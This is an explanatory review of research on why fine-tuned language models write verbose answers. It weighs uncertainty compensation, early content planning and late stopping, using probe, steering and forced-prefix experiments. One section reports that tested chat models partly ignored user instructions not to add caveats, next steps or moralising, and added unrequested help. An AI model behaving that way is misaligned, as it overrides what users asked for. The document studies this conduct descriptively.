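In base models, longer answers nearly always had lower average entropy, as in Han's probe. In chat models, the correlation between length and average entropy was positive in nine of 12 cases. Entropy usually falls as an answer goes on, but it stayed steadier in chat models, so this fall may distort the chat-model comparisons less.

Han's variant may behave more like a base model than a chat model. The name Qwen2.5-1.5B normally denotes the version without Qwen's own chat training, and 240 triplets from 12 cases is little training. Its average entropy was also high. Even if the unit is bits, 2.550 is equivalent to about six equally likely tokens at each step. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, chat models had branching factors of 1.04 to 3.07, and base models 1.23 to 9.49. The comparison is loose because the languages and tasks differ, but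 it is a reason not to assume that long answers from a commercial chatbot would also have low entropy.

The positive correlations don't establish uncertainty compensation either. A longer story or program can have higher entropy because it contains more free choices of wording. Cheng and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that longer outputs stay informative, and they call their method descriptive, not causal.

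Reasoning models also show a positive link between response length and entropy. *PEAR* (2025) found this link in every model family and on all four mathematics benchmarks it examined, although harder problems could raise both. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing correct responses to the same problem, and found that the longer ones had higher average entropy than the shortest. But like other studies of reasoning traces, these two provide little evidence about unrequested advice.

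Whether longer answers have higher or lower entropy therefore depends on the model and the task. Han's probe rules out only the simplest claim, that a model's longer answers always have higher token uncertainty.

The training comparison is better evidence against uncertainty as the main cause of the extra text. The three variants shared a starting model and a set of requests, and differed only in the style of the target answers and the matching instructions. This is unlikely to have left one variant much less informed than the others. Training could still have changed their certainty without changing their knowledge, but a difference in target answers was enough to change how much they wrote.

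### Why the verbosity compensation study can also be right

Zhang, Das and Zhang found more uncertainty in longer answers and Han found less, but the two studies measured quite different things.

| | Verbosity compensation study | Han's uncertainty probe |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Factual questions with reference answers of one to three words | Requests with answers of a phrase or several sentences |
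| What counts as long | More than three tokens | Above the median of 24 answers |
| Models | Four existing chat models | One variant trained to avoid saying too little |
| Measure | Perplexity, or disagreement among sampled answers | Average token entropy and top-two margin |
| Longer answers were | Less certain | More certain |

In replies to Zhang and colleagues' factual questions, the choice of answer makes up a large part of the text. If a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" similar probabilities, that choice can dominate the score of a three-token reply, but it is only a small part of the average over a reply of several sentences.

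Suppose the token that decides the answer has an entropy of 2 bits when the model is unsure and 0 when it is sure, and every other token has 0.5 bits. In a three-token reply, being unsure raises the average entropy per token from 0.33 to 1.0 bits. In a 60-token reply, it raises the average only from 0.49 to 0.53. A test that could easily detect the uncertainty in the short reply might miss it in the long one.

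Studies of error detection run into this problem. *IUQ* (2026) notes that measures based on token probabilities become less effective as answers get longer, so it asks short questions about individual claims. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that also process images, token-level measures lost their advantage on long answers. Its explanation is that the correctness of a long answer depends far less on any single token.

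Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same text. In a test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the probability of the answer rose but the model's stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases, though stated confidence fell in only 51. Other models did not show this exact pattern, but their measures also conflicted to some extent. "More certain" in Han's probe therefore means only that the next tokens were more predictable.

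Both findings could be correct. Uncertainty might turn a one-word answer into a phrase, while training determines whether a model adds two sentences of advice. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the training, and Han did not vary how much the model knew, so neither study tests the other's explanation directly.

### Other models and a shared system prompt

In the main experiment, each variant also had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The differences in length might have come from that wording and not from the learned answers. Han therefore trained the variants again with a common system prompt, at two model sizes. These are the average lengths over the three requests:

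| Model | Baseline | Anti-underanswering | Minimal-boundary | Anti-underanswering minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.75 | 93.30 | 31.55 | +43.55 (37.35 to 49.61) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.05 | 81.67 | 27.34 | +48.62 (44.25 to 52.99) |

The gaps are about four times the average gap in the main experiment, and this time the minimal-boundary variant wrote the least. The separate system prompts therefore can't explain the main result. But the size of the effect evidently depends a lot on how the variants are set up, since the small baseline alone rose from about 23 characters to almost 50.

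The 7B model has nearly five times as many parameters as the smaller model and presumably knows more, but the gap did not shrink. If missing knowledge caused the extra text, a more knowledgeable model should have been easier to keep brief. The comparison is confounded, however, because the larger model had already been through chat training.

The ordering of the variants was less consistent in other tests of the 7B model. When asked for a minimal answer, the minimal-boundary variant averaged 48.17 characters, the baseline 56.83 and the anti-underanswering variant 128.00. But averaged over the whole set of related requests, the minimal-boundary variant gave the longest answers of the three, at 129.56 characters, even though it was trained to keep to minimal answers.

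Han also repeated the main comparison in English with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The anti-underanswering variant again gave the longest answers under all three requests, 83 to 91 characters longer than the baseline's. The minimal-boundary variant's answers were between the two in length, as in the first experiment.

The anti-underanswering variant wrote longer answers in two model families, two languages and two sizes of Qwen model, but all of these checks come from the original preprint. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a detailed criticism of it.

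### Further training in either direction

If length comes from training, more training should be able to increase or reduce it. Han tried this on the small Qwen variants, using either further fine-tuning or training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are the average lengths under two of the requests:

| Training | Say enough, but don't ramble | Cover only the current request |
|---|---|---|
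| Baseline | 23.44 | 22.16 |
| Baseline, then fine-tuning against under-answering | 92.08 | 97.42 |
| Baseline, then a preference for fuller answers | 51.08 | 47.17 |
| Anti-underanswering | 33.78 | 40.38 |
| Anti-underanswering, then a preference for minimal answers | 14.25 | 13.00 |
| Minimal-boundary | 28.74 | 27.28 |
| Minimal-boundary, then a preference for baseline answers | 34.58 | 21.67 |

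Fine-tuning against under-answering after the baseline stage roughly quadrupled answer length. Preference training for fuller answers had a smaller effect, and its interval under the first request just included zero. The effect was also inconsistent, and Han reports the strongest usable run, so the average effect may be smaller than reported.

The reversal is more informative about uncertainty. Training the anti-underanswering variant to prefer minimal answers shortened its answers by more than half, and both intervals for the change exclude zero. This stage presumably taught the model which answers to prefer and gave it few new facts. The model became brief without any obvious gain in knowledge, which is easier to explain if its long answers were a habit than if they compensated for uncertainty.

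Its answers may have become too brief. They were 13 to 14 characters long, much shorter than the baseline's, and we can't tell from length alone whether they were sufficient. The attempt to move the minimal-boundary variant back towards baseline behaviour was less successful, as the length of its answers did not clearly change under either request.

Each of these later stages was tested on 12 items per request, compared with 50 for the original variants, and the items are not the same, so some of the differences could come from the questions.

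The pattern held only partly in SmolLM2. Fine-tuning the baseline against under-answering did not change the length of its answers under two of the requests and reduced it under the third, from 174.0 to 154.0 characters. Preference training for minimal answers cut the anti-underanswering variant's excess length over the baseline by between half and about two-thirds. In the two model families Han tested, preferring shorter answers therefore had a more consistent effect than a second round of expansion.

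### Caveats that survive an instruction

Han then tested six existing models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a Claude model, without training them further. The prompts told them not to add caveats, not to suggest a next step, or not to moralise. Added up over the six models, the results were:

| Instruction | Replies | Obeyed | Partly obeyed | Disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
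| No extra caveats | 72 | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| No next step | 95 | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| No moralising | 47 | 19 | 26 | 2 |

Every model disobeyed the instruction about caveats at least once. For the other two instructions, all the outright disobedience came from a DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters. Han therefore treats caveats as the most stable remaining behaviour. Moralising was more common in a milder form, though, and remained at least partly in 28 of 47 replies, compared with 30 of 72 for caveats. The test did not measure the models' certainty, so even the caveats are weak evidence that the models were in doubt.

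A trained habit of adding caveats can be fairly easy to switch off. When Han trained a small model to give more complete caveats and then asked for none, the model obeyed in nine of 12 replies and partly obeyed in the other three. Emojis were even easier to suppress, since after training that encouraged them, none of 48 test replies contained an emoji that the user hadn't requested. Not every trained habit persists, which suggests that something about completeness and extra help makes them harder to suppress.

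### The target answers had different lengths

The experiment's main weakness is that its target answers differed in length. The anti-underanswering targets were usually longer than the baseline targets, and this gap was larger than the one between the baseline and minimal-boundary targets. The anti-underanswering variant may therefore have learned to write longer answers in general, without learning specifically to avoid omissions.

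Other research makes this plausible. *LongWriter* (2024) varied the maximum answer length in fine-tuning data and found that the trained models' maximum output length rose with it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) suggests that the long outputs of models trained with ordinary fine-tuning often reflect rambling, repetition or imitation of the training data's style.

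But models do not simply copy the length of their targets. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that tends to write long answers, on human-written answers. On two datasets, the ratio of its answer length to the target length rose to 1.24 and 1.26 times its original value. Han's minimal-boundary variant is another exception, since it wrote more than the baseline in the main experiment.

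Han acknowledges the problem and does not claim a causal estimate with length held constant, but gives two reasons to think that target length is not the full explanation. First, the gap between the anti-underanswering and baseline variants was larger and more stable than the gap between the baseline and minimal-boundary variants. Second, the anti-underanswering variant tended to keep writing after it had given a sufficient answer. Rewriting all targets to the same length would be a useful test, but Han warns that it could introduce differences in their quality.

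The first reason is weak because the lengths of the targets had the same pattern. If the variants had only copied target length, the larger gap would still have been between the anti-underanswering variant and the baseline. The second reason doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, since a model trained on longer targets could also continue past a sufficient answer.

This matters more for Han's claim about suppressibility than for uncertainty compensation. Whether the variant learned to avoid omissions or just to write longer answers, it wrote more because of its training targets, and nobody had to make it less certain first.

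## Planning too much content before writing

Han's experiment shows that training can lengthen answers, but we can't tell from length alone whether a variant planned too much content from the start or failed to stop once it had said enough. It isn't obvious how a model could plan content in advance, since it writes one token at a time and never revises earlier ones.

### What planning means for a token-by-token writer

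Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A hidden state can carry information about text many tokens ahead. This information is a plan only if it is present early and affects what the model writes later.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn this idea into a test. By their definition, a model is planning for a later word if a component of an earlier hidden state meets two conditions:

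- The component promotes the later word, meaning that the word is among the top candidates when the researchers translate the component into scores for the vocabulary.
- Suppressing the component at that early position changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later word, and the word itself disappears from the output.

If suppressing the component makes a difference only just before the word appears, the model is improvising.

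Nainani and colleagues' main example is a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of this line, before it had written any of the next one. It normally ended the couplet with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no component in Gemma that met both conditions. The components that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised its rhyme.

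On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. When one task required arranging digits into the largest possible number, a component promoted the word "sort" just before the first line of code. When the researchers suppressed that component, the model began with a different command, never sorted the digits and failed the tests. The base version of Gemma also planned, though less successfully, so chat training may refine planning rather than create it.

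A model can select too much content with or without a plan of this kind. In the reply that gives Australia's history before naming Canberra, a hidden state at the end of the question might already favour a historical overview. Or the model might happen to begin with "Australia is a federation", and each later sentence follows from the one before. Both cases count as planning overshoot because the surplus text comes before the answer.

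### Predicting an answer's length from the prompt

The best evidence that a model's hidden states contain something like a plan for length comes from Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?* They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state:

$$\hat{T} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\hat{T}$ is the predicted length of the answer in tokens. If $h$ consisted of only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 10, 5 and 20 and a constant of 30, it would predict $20 - 5 + 10 + 30 = 55$ tokens. The real probe used thousands of numbers from every layer. Because it can only weight and add, a good prediction means that the hidden state already contains the information in a simple form.

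The researchers tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of ordinary questions and two counting tasks. They compared the probe with a guess that is the same for every prompt, the median length in that set. These are the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

| Questions | Median guess | Probe | Probe's error as a share of the guess's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 |
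| MATH (competition mathematics) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 |
| Counting up to a number | 150.2 | 29.7 | 0.20 |
| Counting down from a number | 150.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 |

The probe did better than the median guess in every combination of model and task. Across all three models, its error on ordinary questions was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the guess.

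Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because sampling produces answers of different lengths from the same prompt. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each GSM8K question, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. A prediction from the prompt alone can't have a much smaller error than that, so it could improve on the median guess by about 24 tokens at most. The probe improved on it by 16 tokens.

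Part of this improvement doesn't require a plan. A statistical model that used only the prompt's length and words achieved half the probe's improvement, with an error of 50.5 tokens. The other half must come from something other than these surface features, but that could still be a property of the question. For example, a hidden state that represents how many steps a problem needs would also predict the length of the answer.

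The probe doesn't measure length in general either. Merzouk and colleagues trained another type of probe, which predicts the remaining length after each token, and tested it on different kinds of questions from those it was trained on. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median guess in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on counting did so in only two of 28. For Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70.2 for the median guess.

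The experiments also differed from everyday chat. For the ordinary questions, including the trivia, the researchers told the models that they solve problems step by step, so the probes were predicting answers with requested working rather than unrequested advice. They also excluded answers that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed 31% of Llama's test answers on OpenThoughts. An excessive plan might be easiest to see in those answers.

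In most cases, the hidden states gain information about length while the model writes, so the prediction isn't a fixed budget. Merzouk and colleagues compared the probe that reads every hidden state with a countdown that takes the prediction at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token. The probe was better by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the countdown was better by that much in five. On GSM8K with Llama, the average error was 36.6 tokens for the probe and 44.0 for the countdown.

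### Changing the length by changing the hidden state

The passenger's problem applies to all these predictions, since the model might never use the information that the probe finds. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by steering. They took the weights that the probe gives to one layer of Llama, treated them as a direction, and pushed the hidden state along it while the model answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. A positive push should lengthen the answers and a negative one should shorten them. At layer 24, this is what happened:

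| Strength of the push | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 155.3 | 212.7 | 227.1 | 240.0 | 282.9 |
| Answers that reached the limit | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

At layer 24, the direction can be used to control answer length, but its effect is predictable only from −8 to +8. At +12, the average rose to 741.2 tokens and 58% of answers reached the limit. The effect was less predictable at other layers. A push of +4 shortened answers at layer 8, but at layer 16 it made 67.1% of them reach the limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and this range after seeing the results.

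They didn't push the hidden state in random directions for comparison, so other directions might have changed the length too. They also didn't check whether the steered answers were correct.

Steering is weaker evidence of planning than the rhyme experiment because it was applied at every token. This could lengthen an answer just by making the EOS token less likely at each step, without any early choice of content. Nainani and colleagues instead change one early position and look for effects later. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they haven't shown that the model uses the length information without intervention.

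### Small bans that shrink the whole answer

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, provide behavioural evidence that a model may settle on the amount of content early. They added trivial bans, such as not using commas or the word "the", to requests for explanations or advice. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were 49% of their usual length when it answered directly under a ban, and 96% when it first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to comply. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 13% and 59%.

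The models could therefore write much fuller answers under the ban than they did when the ban came with the question. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a planning failure. However, rewriting is easier because the model already has a complete text, and in this experiment it was also explicitly told to stay comprehensive. The recovery therefore does not clearly show that an early plan caused the short answers.

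Banning conversational openers such as "Certainly!" had a similar effect, cutting Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113. The wording of an opening can apparently affect how much text follows, even when that wording is unrelated to doubt about the answer.

The same researchers also trained probes to predict answer length from the prompt's last hidden state. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 in five chat models and was negative in the base models they tested. This agrees with Merzouk and colleagues' result, but the probes had only 120 prompts to learn from, and two-thirds of those contained a ban. Prompts with a ban had much shorter answers, so a probe could do well just by detecting the ban.

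Models can carry information about length without having a target for it. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, changed the length of summaries by scaling a few units in an early layer. They had found those units by predicting how many tokens the model had already written, not how many it would write in total. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, attribute models' failure to meet requested word counts to a missing internal representation of length. They improved compliance by training models to count the words in their own answers. Their explanation doesn't contradict the probe results, because a model may carry a rough forecast of its answer and still be unable to write exactly 100 words on request.

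### A long forecast is not an overshoot

Planning overshoot requires the forecast length of an answer, $\hat{T}$, to exceed $B$, the length of the minimum sufficient answer. Even a perfect forecast therefore doesn't show that the answer will be too long.

A long predicted answer can contain only what the user asked for, as in the counting tasks. Counting down from 200 to 0, for example, takes several hundred tokens. The probe often predicted long answers on the counting task, and its predictions of Llama's lengths were off by only 5.3 tokens on average. Merzouk and colleagues had no minimum sufficient answers for the other tasks, so they couldn't measure how much of the predicted text was surplus.

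Some of the planned content is probably unnecessary, because models can often solve the same problems in fewer tokens. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate how much text remains at each step. Given only the prompt, the largest version's estimates were off by an average of 9.8% on mathematics and 17.1% on general instructions. The researchers then used a version of it to favour tokens that should lead to shorter answers. At an average of about 200 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B still solved about 63% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 6% when they simply cut answers off to reach the same average. A forecast of a model's usual answer length is therefore a poor guide to the length it needs.

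A length forecast also covers any text after the point where the model could have stopped. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" and then adds 40 tokens of travel advice. A probe trained on its answers would learn to predict slightly more than 40 tokens from the prompt alone. This is stopping persistence, because all the surplus comes after the sufficient answer. But the probe would predict the same length if the model put 40 tokens of history first, so the prediction doesn't show whether the surplus comes before or after the answer.

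### Tighter wording or less content

Han tested whether the extra text consists of surplus content or only of loose wording by comparing a model's ordinary answers with its answers to two kinds of request. One is for the same content in fewer words (same-information compression), and the other is to leave content out (true pruning). A compressed version of the reply about Canberra's history would still mention the federation and the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, but a pruned one would only name the capital.

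Han ran the test on the English-language SmolLM2 versions of the baseline and of the variant trained not to under-answer. These are the average lengths in characters, with the share of the ordinary length in brackets:

| Answer | Baseline | Anti-underanswering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 278.0 | 337.1 | 59.1 |
| Same information, compressed | 172.9 (62%) | 251.7 (75%) | 78.8 |
| Content removed | 99.8 (36%) | 117.5 (35%) | 17.7 |

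Most of the anti-underanswering variant's extra length seems to have come from additional content. If the variant had only been using more words to say the same things, compressing the wording should have shortened its answers more than the baseline's. Compression shortened them by 25%, compared with 38% for the baseline, so the difference in length grew. Pruning content reduced that difference to 17.7 characters, 70% less than in the ordinary answers. Compression achieved 59% of the reduction that pruning did in the baseline, but only 39% in the variant.

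The evidence is weak partly because length doesn't show whether the compressed answers kept all their information. If the baseline dropped some content when asked only to tighten its wording, it would look better at compression than it was. The anti-underanswering variant might also have been worse at following that request. Pruning shortened both variants' answers by almost the same proportion, so they differ mainly in how they responded to the request for compression.

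Pruning also doesn't show when the model chose the extra content. Removing an opening paragraph of history or a closing offer of help shortens an answer, but only the opening paragraph is planning overshoot. The pruning result is therefore better evidence against loose wording than for an early plan.

Han describes the same pattern in the original 1.5B Qwen variants, but not in the 7B model. The 7B anti-underanswering variant's answers averaged 100.62 characters ordinarily, 79.25 when it was asked to compress and 83.12 when it was asked to prune. Compression therefore shortened answers by 21% and pruning by 17%, whereas pruning had the larger effect in SmolLM2. Neither request brought the variant close to the baseline, which averaged between 27.75 and 32.62 characters in all three conditions. Han treats the 7B result as secondary because it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. This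 caution is fair, but it also applies to the SmolLM2 result, since that test relied on the same kind of request.

### Where doubt could enter the plan

Uncertainty might make a model plan a longer answer, which would link uncertainty compensation to planning overshoot. If so, the length forecast at the end of the prompt should be higher when the model is less sure of the answer, even for questions that need the same amount of text. Merzouk and colleagues didn't compare their forecasts with answer uncertainty, but they did examine a moment in the middle of an answer when a model appears to change its mind.

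That moment comes at the token "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they correct or recheck their work. The researchers found the token 55 times in 1,287 answers by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K questions, spread across 45 of the answers. They measured how much the predicted remaining length changed from the previous token to "Wait", then compared this with the change at 5,500 other tokens from similar positions in other answers, on which the probe had been about as accurate.

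The prediction rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by an average of 0.7 at other positions. A perfect prediction would normally fall by 1 at each step, since the model has written one of the remaining tokens. The prediction rose at 95% of "Wait" tokens, compared with 48% of other positions. Of the 7,938 different tokens in these answers, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

In one example, the model had apparently finished, and the probe predicted that 71 tokens remained. At the word "Wait", the prediction jumped to 277. About 800 tokens actually remained, so the prediction moved in the right direction but was still far too low. Merzouk and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the direction of the change, and took it from the answers on which the probe had the largest errors. The larger sample has a similar problem, because all 55 cases came from the half of the answers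 on which the probe was least accurate.

The increase at "Wait" may mean that the model has detected a possible mistake and expects to do more work, but Merzouk and colleagues warn that the probe may simply be responding to the token itself. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, so a probe could learn to add about 70 tokens whenever it appears, whatever the rest of the hidden state contains. Their comparison can't rule this out because it matched positions but not words. *Length Value Model* found similarly that predicted length rose at "wait", "think" and "try" and fell at "therefore" and "clearly", but that predictor could have learned the same association.

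The jump could also be a correct forecast that doesn't reflect any doubt. Suppose that, after finishing a solution, a model has a 90% chance of ending its answer and a 10% chance of writing "Wait" and then 80 more tokens. Before the software picks a token, the expected remainder is about 8 tokens. If it picks "Wait", the expected remainder rises to 80, even if the model rechecks a tenth of its answers at random. Like opening an answer with "The", writing "Wait" commits the model to more text without showing how certain it was.

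## Continuing after the answer is sufficient

A reasoning model shows stopping persistence when it writes "Wait" after a finished solution, where it could have ended. A chat model does the same when it answers "Canberra" and then goes on to discuss the weather.

### Stopping as a repeated choice

After each sentence, an answer either ends or continues. Let $s_k$ be the chance that it ends after $k$ surplus sentences, given that it has got that far, so $s_0$ is the chance of stopping as soon as the answer is sufficient. The chance of exactly $n$ surplus sentences is the product of $n$ decisions to continue and one to stop:

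$$P(n) = s_n \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} (1 - s_k).$$

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of stopping once its answer is sufficient, 0.5 after one surplus sentence and 0.8 after two. It will then write exactly two surplus sentences in $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of answers.

The probability of stopping doesn't have to rise steadily. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns from two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." If both are equally common, the EOS token should have a probability of 0.5 after "boy". After the comma, that probability should drop to almost zero until the second clause ends. Similarly, a chat model that has begun an offer of help can't sensibly stop until it has finished the offer, so one missed stop usually adds at least a clause.

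The method used to pick tokens also affects whether an answer stops. Greedy decoding picks the EOS token only when no other token is more likely. Suppose the most likely other token after "Canberra." has a probability of 0.38. If training lowers the EOS probability from 0.40 to 0.35, the model goes from always stopping there to never stopping there. Other methods consider only a shortlist of likely tokens at each step. Choi and colleagues point out that an answer may then never end, because the EOS token may never be on the shortlist.

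### How fine-tuning teaches an ending

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model when to stop at the same time as it teaches what to write. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, show this by splitting the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, into two parts. Let $p$ be the model's probability of stopping at some point, and let $q(z)$ be its probability of writing the token $z$ if it doesn't stop. When the target answer continues with $z$, the loss is

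$$-\log\big[(1-p)\,q(z)\big] = -\log(1-p) - \log q(z).$$

Every ordinary token in a target answer also trains the model not to stop there, because the first part of the loss shrinks as the probability of stopping, $p$, falls. For example, the target might be "Canberra. Autumn is a pleasant time to visit." If the model has a 0.6 chance of stopping after "Canberra." and a 0.1 chance of writing "Autumn" if it continues, the loss on "Autumn" is 1.32 bits for continuing plus 3.32 bits for the choice of word. Training reduces both parts, and only the end of the target trains the model to stop.

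Leaving out the EOS token during training can greatly lower a model's benchmark score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model whose score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27% to 25.14% after further training. Restoring the EOS token raised the score to 66.44%. The model had been giving correct answers and then continuing to write, which caused the automatic scorer to reject them, so the higher score did not reflect an improvement at the tasks.

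Han tested whether learning the EOS token alone is enough to shorten answers. Some versions of the model learned only from the first part of each target answer, others also learned from the EOS token, and others also from the tail span, the text at the end of the target. Adding the EOS token shortened the answers, but adding the tail span shortened them more.

A model seems to learn more about when to stop from training on the final span of an answer than from training on the end-of-sequence (EOS) token alone. This is plausible because EOS can become likely only after text that sounds finished. But the final span also contains many more tokens, so part of its advantage may come from the additional training.

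### Giving the model a finished answer

In a forced-prefix test, the researcher begins the model's reply with a sufficient answer, such as "Canberra", and observes whether the model stops there. Every model in the comparison continues from the same words, so a longer introduction can't account for any difference between them.

Han ran this test on the baseline, anti-underanswering and minimal-boundary variants, with 100 continuations for each. Average continuations are in Chinese characters:

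| Variant | Immediate stops, 1.5B | Average continuation, 1.5B | Immediate stops, 7B | Average continuation, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 | 2.54 | 49 | 11.40 |
| Anti-underanswering | 48 | 4.08 | 3 | 52.90 |
| Minimal-boundary | 63 | 2.51 | 71 | 6.89 |

In the 1.5B model, the anti-underanswering variant was less likely than the other two to stop immediately, but the effect on length was small. It averaged 1.54 more characters than the baseline, with a 95% interval (−0.01 to 3.66) that just includes zero. When the variants continued, they added only a few words. Dividing each average by the share of answers that continued gives about 6.7 characters for the baseline and 7.8 for the anti-underanswering variant, so most of the gap comes from that variant continuing more often.

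The gap also depended on the prompt. When the user asked the model to cover only the current request, the gap was 3.22 characters (0.56 to 7.28). Under a neutral prompt it was −0.14 (−1.48 to 0.84), which shows no sign of persistence. Oddly, the request for a narrow answer made the gap larger, perhaps because the small model again didn't understand the instruction.

The result for the 7B model is much clearer. After the same sufficient answers, the anti-underanswering variant wrote 41.50 more characters than the baseline (36.62 to 46.39), and it stopped immediately in only three cases. An immediate stop was a label that an annotator could assign for the 7B model, whereas for the 1.5B model it meant that no more characters followed. The stopping counts are therefore comparable between the three variants of one size, but not strictly comparable between the two sizes.

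### A late stop, but not an endless answer

The 7B model's three immediate stops might suggest that it had almost lost the ability to end an answer. The stopping formula shows otherwise. If the chance of stopping had stayed at 3% after every sentence, the average number of surplus sentences would have been

$$\frac{1-s}{s} = \frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 32.$$

Even at ten characters each, 32 sentences would total 320 characters, about six times the observed average of 52.90. Differences between questions can't explain the gap. If the stopping chance were constant within each question but above 3% for some questions and below it for others, the expected average would be even higher, because the questions with the lowest chances would produce very long answers.

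The chance of stopping must therefore rise after the first addition, unless a limit on output length cut the continuations short. If a sentence takes about 20 characters, the answers that continued had an average of 2.7 surplus sentences. The chance of stopping after each surplus sentence would then be about 37%, compared with 3% before the first.

So the variant had learned to end its answers, but it usually stopped a little after the answer was sufficient, much as its training targets did. This fits a learned habit better than a general failure to produce the EOS token, which would have kept the probability of stopping low throughout.

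### How much of the extra length comes late

Comparing the forced-prefix gaps with the gaps in complete answers gives a rough idea of how much surplus text comes after the sufficient answer. The table shows how many more characters the anti-underanswering variant wrote than the baseline:

| Model | Complete answers | After a sufficient prefix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, asked to cover only the current request | 18.22 | 3.22 | 18% |
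| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 87.3 | 52.7 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.62 | 41.50 | 85% |

These ratios aren't true shares of the surplus, because a model may behave differently after a supplied answer than after its own. Even so, late continuation could account for most of the difference in the 7B model but only a small part of it in the 1.5B model. Han reasonably concludes that both planning and stopping contribute, but their balance evidently varies a great deal between models.

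Further training also changes how much a model writes after its answer is sufficient. Fine-tuning the 1.5B baseline against under-answering raised its average continuation from 2.54 to 55.83 characters. Training the anti-underanswering variant to prefer minimal answers cut its average from 4.08 to 1.00 characters. Each of these later tests used only 12 prefixes, but both intervals for the change exclude zero.

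Fine-tuning the SmolLM2 baseline against under-answering cut the average continuation after a sufficient prefix from 80.3 characters to 9.4, but left complete answers about as long as before under two of the requests. A model can thus become much better at stopping after a supplied answer without writing shorter answers of its own. This is hard to explain if a single tendency towards length controls both the continuations and the complete answers.

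### A preference for one more sentence

A model might continue after a sufficient answer simply because, at the point where it could stop, it gives another sentence a higher probability than stopping. Han looked for this preference with a branch-point probe, which compares the average log-probabilities a model gives to different continuations from the same point. The differences were too weak to explain the extra text.

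A slight bias toward continuing can noticeably lengthen an answer because it applies at every token. Suppose one model has a constant 10% chance of stopping after each token and another has a 7% chance. The first writes an average of 9 further tokens and the second about 13. The probe is therefore better evidence against a strong bias at a single point than against a slight bias throughout the answer.

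### Sorting answers by where the surplus begins

Han also labelled 80 answers from the Qwen variants. Planning failures, where the surplus text came before the sufficient answer, made up 10%. Stopping failures, where it came after, made up 23.75%, and another 10% were a mixture of the two. The remaining 56.25% had neither problem or received some other label.

The balance changed with the request. The percentages imply 40 answers for each:

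| Request | Planning failures | Stopping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the current request | 17.5% (7 answers) | 12.5% (5 answers) |
| Add no help I didn't ask for | 2.5% (1 answer) | 35% (14 answers) |

The second row shows a clear imbalance, which supports the claim that models asked to give no extra help mostly fail by adding something at the end. The counts in the first row differ by only two answers, which barely supports the claim that asking models to keep to the subject produces more planning failures than stopping failures.

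The labels also depend on a judgement about when an answer became sufficient. This is easy to decide for an answer like "Canberra", but two readers of a paragraph of advice could reasonably choose different sentences as the point where it became sufficient, and so disagree about whether the surplus text came early or late.

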